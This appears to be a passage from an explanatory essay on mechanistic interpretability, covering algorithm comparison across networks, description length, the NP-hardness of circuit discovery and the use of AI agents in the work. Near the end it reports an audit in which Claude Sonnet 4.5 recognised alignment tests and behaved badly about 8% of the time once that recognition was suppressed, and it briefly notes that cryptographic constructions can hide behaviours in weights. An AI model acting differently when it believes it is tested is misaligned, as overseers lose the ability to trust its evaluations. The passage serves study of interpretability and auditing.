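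The complicated maps of Sutter and colleagues also did poorly on new inputs. Their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. A map that had only learned a list of names would fail in this way. Testing on new inputs therefore rules out some of the worst explanations, but it can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions about everything the investigator tests. That is a problem for someone who wants to know whether a dog classifier compares ears before muzzles, though it may not be for someone who only wants to predict the classifier's outputs.

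### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing an explanation by asking only whether two networks use the same algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they compare activations, which is how they separated sorting algorithms from counting ones.

Sun and Toneva also applied the method to language models that complete sentences about Mary and John, making variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task. Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia models used different circuits for this task. Sun and Toneva's similarity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. If such scores are reliable, investigators could study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to Pythia-2.8B. However,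 some pairs from different families were unexpectedly similar, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

The method still requires assumptions. To make the variants, investigators must know which parts of a network matter for the task, and several circuits may fit. The theory must also limit which alignment maps count, because if all of them do, every network implements every algorithm and the comparison is meaningless. Sun and Toneva's results on the method's accuracy are also weaker when the proposed algorithm is very abstract, since networks that implement such an algorithm can differ greatly in their details.

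Different activations may not always mean different algorithms. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) changes the weights of nonlinear networks without changing their outputs, producing some networks with minimal representations and others with expanded ones. This redundancy could cause a low similarity score between two networks. Nor does a high score show which explanation is correct, because two identical copies of Méloux and colleagues' exclusive-or network would match perfectly, yet each would still have about 45,500 circuit interpretations.

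## Could the algorithm be too long or too costly to find?

Even an investigator who would accept any algorithm that fits a network might fail to get one. Every accurate description of the network may be too long for anyone to use, or a short one may exist but take too much computation to find. Either problem can occur without the other. The combination of a safe, for example, is short but can take years to find.

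### Rules and lists

Some networks have no short description. Rolnick and Körding trained networks to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. With two possible labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the points, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits. So fewer than one labelling in a thousand has a description more than 1% shorter than the plain list of labels. At the other extreme, one line of trigonometry covers all 12,769 pairs in modular addition.

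A classifier of photographs probably lies somewhere in between. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Körding (2019) argue that it may well be too close to the incompressible end for us to understand. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set leaves out much that would improve a player's results.

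Lillicrap and Körding think that recognising objects is hard to compress because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. Similarly, nobody could work out what a Pomeranian looks like from a description of a Great Dane, so a breed classifier has to store something about each breed.

They also reject Marr's use of a bottle of gas to show why we need higher-level descriptions. Temperature and pressure can summarize a gas because its atoms are all alike and keep little trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. The neurons of a trained network also differ from one another, though their history is shorter.

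According to Lillicrap and Körding, we can still describe briefly how the network came about. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and the rest of the information comes from the training data. They recommend that neuroscientists, too, concentrate on how brains develop and learn. This advice is useful for building another network, but it doesn't replace an algorithmic explanation, because we can't tell from the training code and a million photographs whether the finished classifier relies on muzzles or cushions.

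A description of a network's algorithm can be much shorter than the list of its weights. Lillicrap and Körding cite attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These attempts could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, but that is still only about 1/600 of AlexNet's 60 million. Pruning left one of Do and colleagues' picture-drawing networks with about a sixteenth of its weights. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that estimates of a network's description length usually fall during grokking, the delayed generalisation seen in the modular-addition networks. Training can therefore shorten the algorithm, at least when the task has a short rule to find.

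However, 100,000 numbers are too many to read, and Lillicrap and Körding stress that the compressed networks are no more understandable than the originals. Pruning for one behaviour leaves much less to read, such as the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement, but a classifier or language model has many behaviours.

A long description might still be usable if people can consult it one part at a time. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka take this view, arguing that a network is complex as a whole but can be broken down into small, meaningful components. Similarly, a programmer can find and repair the part of an operating system that controls the printer without reading the rest of the code. A breed classifier might have one short procedure for comparing a dog with a stored list of features, and a long table with a row for each breed. The table could not be compressed much,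 but people could still look up a single breed in it.

Lillicrap and Körding's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the description's length, not its organisation. The reply works only if people can understand each part without knowing most of the others. If a network has 1,000 features that act independently, 1,000 short descriptions will cover them. If every pair of features also interacts in its own way, the investigator needs another 499,500 descriptions. Researchers don't know which case a large classifier is closer to. Lillicrap and Körding allow that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, and suggest that others look for a proof that this is impossible.

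### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation it takes to find a small circuit for some behaviour, if one exists, in a fully connected network with ReLU neurons. A circuit here is a set of the network's neurons together with the connections between them, with everything else deleted. One version of the problem gives a network M, an input x and a limit u, and the task is to find a circuit C with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or report that none exists.

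An investigator could try every subset of neurons, but a network with only 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that if P ≠ NP, no method can avoid this kind of explosion on every network. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which is a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Almost all computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

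The proof turns the clique problem, which is known to be hard, into a search for a circuit. The task is to decide whether a group contains k people who all know one another. For k = 3, we build a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other. A single input switches on all the person neurons. Each pair neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the activations for the two people, so deleting either person's neuron switches it off. The output is "yes" if at least three pair neurons are active.

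Now we look for a circuit of at most eight neurons that still outputs "yes". It needs the input, the output and three pair neurons, which leaves room for three people. Three people form three pairs only if they all know one another. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat all know one another, and Dan knows only Ann. Then the neurons for Ann, Bob, Cat and their three pairs, together with the input and the output, form an eight-neuron circuit. If Bob and Cat did not know each other, the three remaining pairs would involve all four people, and the smallest circuit would have nine neurons.

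So a fast method for finding small circuits would also find cliques quickly, and could therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. The problem is hard even for shallow networks, since the network in this proof has only four layers, counting the input and output. Searching only for small circuits is also hard. With 1,000 people and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups to check.

Adolfi and colleagues classified many other problems in the same way:

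| Problem | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that matches the network on one input | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Find one that matches it on every input | Harder still, unless two classes that most researchers think differ are equal |
| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | Hard |
| Find a few neurons to patch so that given inputs produce another input's output | Hard |
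| Count the circuits that match the network on one input | Hard |
| Find a matching circuit and one neuron that it can't do without | Polynomial time |
| Find neurons that are strongly active on one set of inputs and not on another | Polynomial time |
| Check whether an output survives the removal of any neurons from a short list | Feasible while the list stays short |

Even an approximate answer can be hard to find. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or one whose size is arbitrarily close to the minimum in percentage terms. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally. These results do not rule out a method that guarantees a circuit at most, say, ten times the minimum size.

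Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is harder, because even checking a proposed circuit may mean searching through all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset often fail elsewhere. One example is the pruned circuits that chose the right pronoun except when both people in the sentence had the same sex.

### What fast methods find instead

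The sixth problem in the table is easy because its requirement is weaker. An investigator can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the original output, and at least one of its neurons is essential to that output. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal.

In the network for Ann and her friends, suppose the investigator first deletes the neuron for the pair of Ann and Bob. Three pairs are left, so the output is still "yes". Deleting any other pair or person now changes the output, so the search stops at nine neurons and misses the circuit with eight. If the investigator instead deletes the pair of Ann and Dan first and then tries deleting Ann and Bob, the search also stops at nine neurons, including the neuron for Dan, which no longer does anything.

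Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the automated search by Conmy and colleagues succeeds because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. The search removes components one at a time if the effect is small, and is unlikely to solve the hard problems. This would also explain why such searches sometimes keep useless parts and why their results vary with the settings.

Other practical methods make similar compromises. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as an optimisation problem over a model's connections. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) estimates connections without intervening on the model, using computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of locations examined. Doubling the number of locations therefore roughly quadruples the computation, a far smaller increase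 than in an exhaustive search, where it squares the number of subsets to test. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

### Do the hardness results still hold?

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard 3-SAT is. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that any algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model, for which the exponent in the number of steps grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

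Adolfi and colleagues' results do not depend on this hypothesis. The basic ones assume P ≠ NP, which is unproven. Their results about small circuits and shallow networks assume that no algorithm can find cliques of size k among n people in f(k) × nᶜ steps, where f can be any computable function and c is a constant. Such an algorithm could be extremely slow when k is large, but for any fixed k its running time would grow no faster than nᶜ.

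The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this second assumption, so refuting the hypothesis removed one reason to believe the assumption, which could still be true. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses the assumption to recover many results that had relied on the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recover other results from a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which still rules out running times such as 2 to the power n⁰·⁹⁹ for 3-SAT.

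The refutation doesn't make circuits easier to find in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A proof that P = NP would matter much more, because all of these hardness results would then fail.

### Typical networks

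A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most cases that people care about. The satisfiability problem is NP-complete, yet existing programs solve many large examples that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that investigators could translate some circuit problems into satisfiability problems and use those programs.

The networks in Adolfi and colleagues' proofs are also unusual, because their wiring encodes a puzzle. Training on photographs may produce networks whose circuits are easier to find. For example, if a network has many circuits for the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one, although the investigator must then choose between more competing explanations. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful structure, but they think the mixed results of existing methods suggest otherwise. Those results are weak evidence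 about what a better method could do.

Checking that a classifier can do without one of its inputs, rather than one of its neurons, is also hard in general, but the classifier's structure can help. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies a digit classifier that reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The classifier is a decision tree, so Simas could compare its branches instead of trying every combination. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its decisions on 510 test images, but 15 were needed to preserve them on all possible combinations. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for a large neural network.

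Finding the smallest circuit is different from understanding the network. The network for Ann and her friends counts the pairs who know each other and checks whether there are at least three. For a million people and k = 50, only the threshold in that one-sentence description changes, from three to 1,225, but finding the smallest circuit may be hopeless. Conversely, a circuit that gives the right answer on one photograph may tell us little about the general method. The hardness results apply to a particular kind of search, which an investigator who can guess the algorithm may not need.

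These arguments assume that nobody has tried to make the network hard to read. Cryptographic constructions can hide a behaviour so well that no feasible inspection of the weights would reveal it.

### Investigations by AI agents

Much of the effort in interpretability has been human labour, and AI agents can now do some of that work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counted this among the field's successes in December 2025. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues used agents to write descriptions of neurons, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a language model to write programs for individual weights.

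If describing a neuron takes ten minutes, one person would need about 38 years of full-time work to describe the roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. A thousand agents working nonstop at the same speed would need just over three days. A long list of parts is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was when *Zoom In* proposed spending thousands of hours tracing weights.

Agents help less with combinations. The same neurons form about 105 billion pairs, which would take the thousand agents about 2,000 years to examine. Most pairs probably don't matter, but the ones that do still have to be found. Faster agents don't change the worst-case results, which apply to any algorithm, whoever runs it. They could help by noticing structure that people have missed, as Simas did by using the branches of the decision tree. The 2026 results are mostly about describing individual parts,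 and most attempts to describe individual weights failed. The results are therefore better evidence that parts have become easier to describe than that algorithms have become easier to recover.

### Is full recovery necessary?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to stop aiming for a complete account of how a model works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own. The obstacles it lists include superposition across layers, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and backup parts that obscure the effects of interventions. Language models also increasingly work over many steps and use outside tools, which complicates the algorithm to be recovered. Models designed to be interpretable, such as those with very few connections, showed no sign of becoming efficient enough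 for leading systems.

The team now starts with a practical problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and develops new methods only if simple ones fail. Its main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had not behaved badly in any of the company's alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted this direction, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time. They didn't need to know how the model recognised a test or decided what to do next.

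Nanda, who leads the team, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The team's written position is milder. The team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not ask others to stop pursuing it, but wants them to judge their work by results on practical tasks.

Critics object to that standard. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that it forces interpretability methods to compete with methods that never look inside the model, so the research that survives is whatever wins the comparison, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. This is a good reason to fund some basic science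 without an obvious use, but many such projects never find a use, and the argument doesn't help anyone decide which ones to fund.

Several groups have continued with the more ambitious project since the DeepMind post. Bushnaq and colleagues have decomposed most of the weights of a small language model, and Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire have argued that neurons are far more readable than researchers had believed. These results weaken the case for giving up, but most of the obstacles on DeepMind's list remain.

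How much of the algorithm we need also depends on our goal. We may be able to stop a dog classifier from relying on cushions by finding one direction and removing it. But to show that the classifier relies on nothing else irrelevant to the breed, we would have to account for everything that affects its answers.
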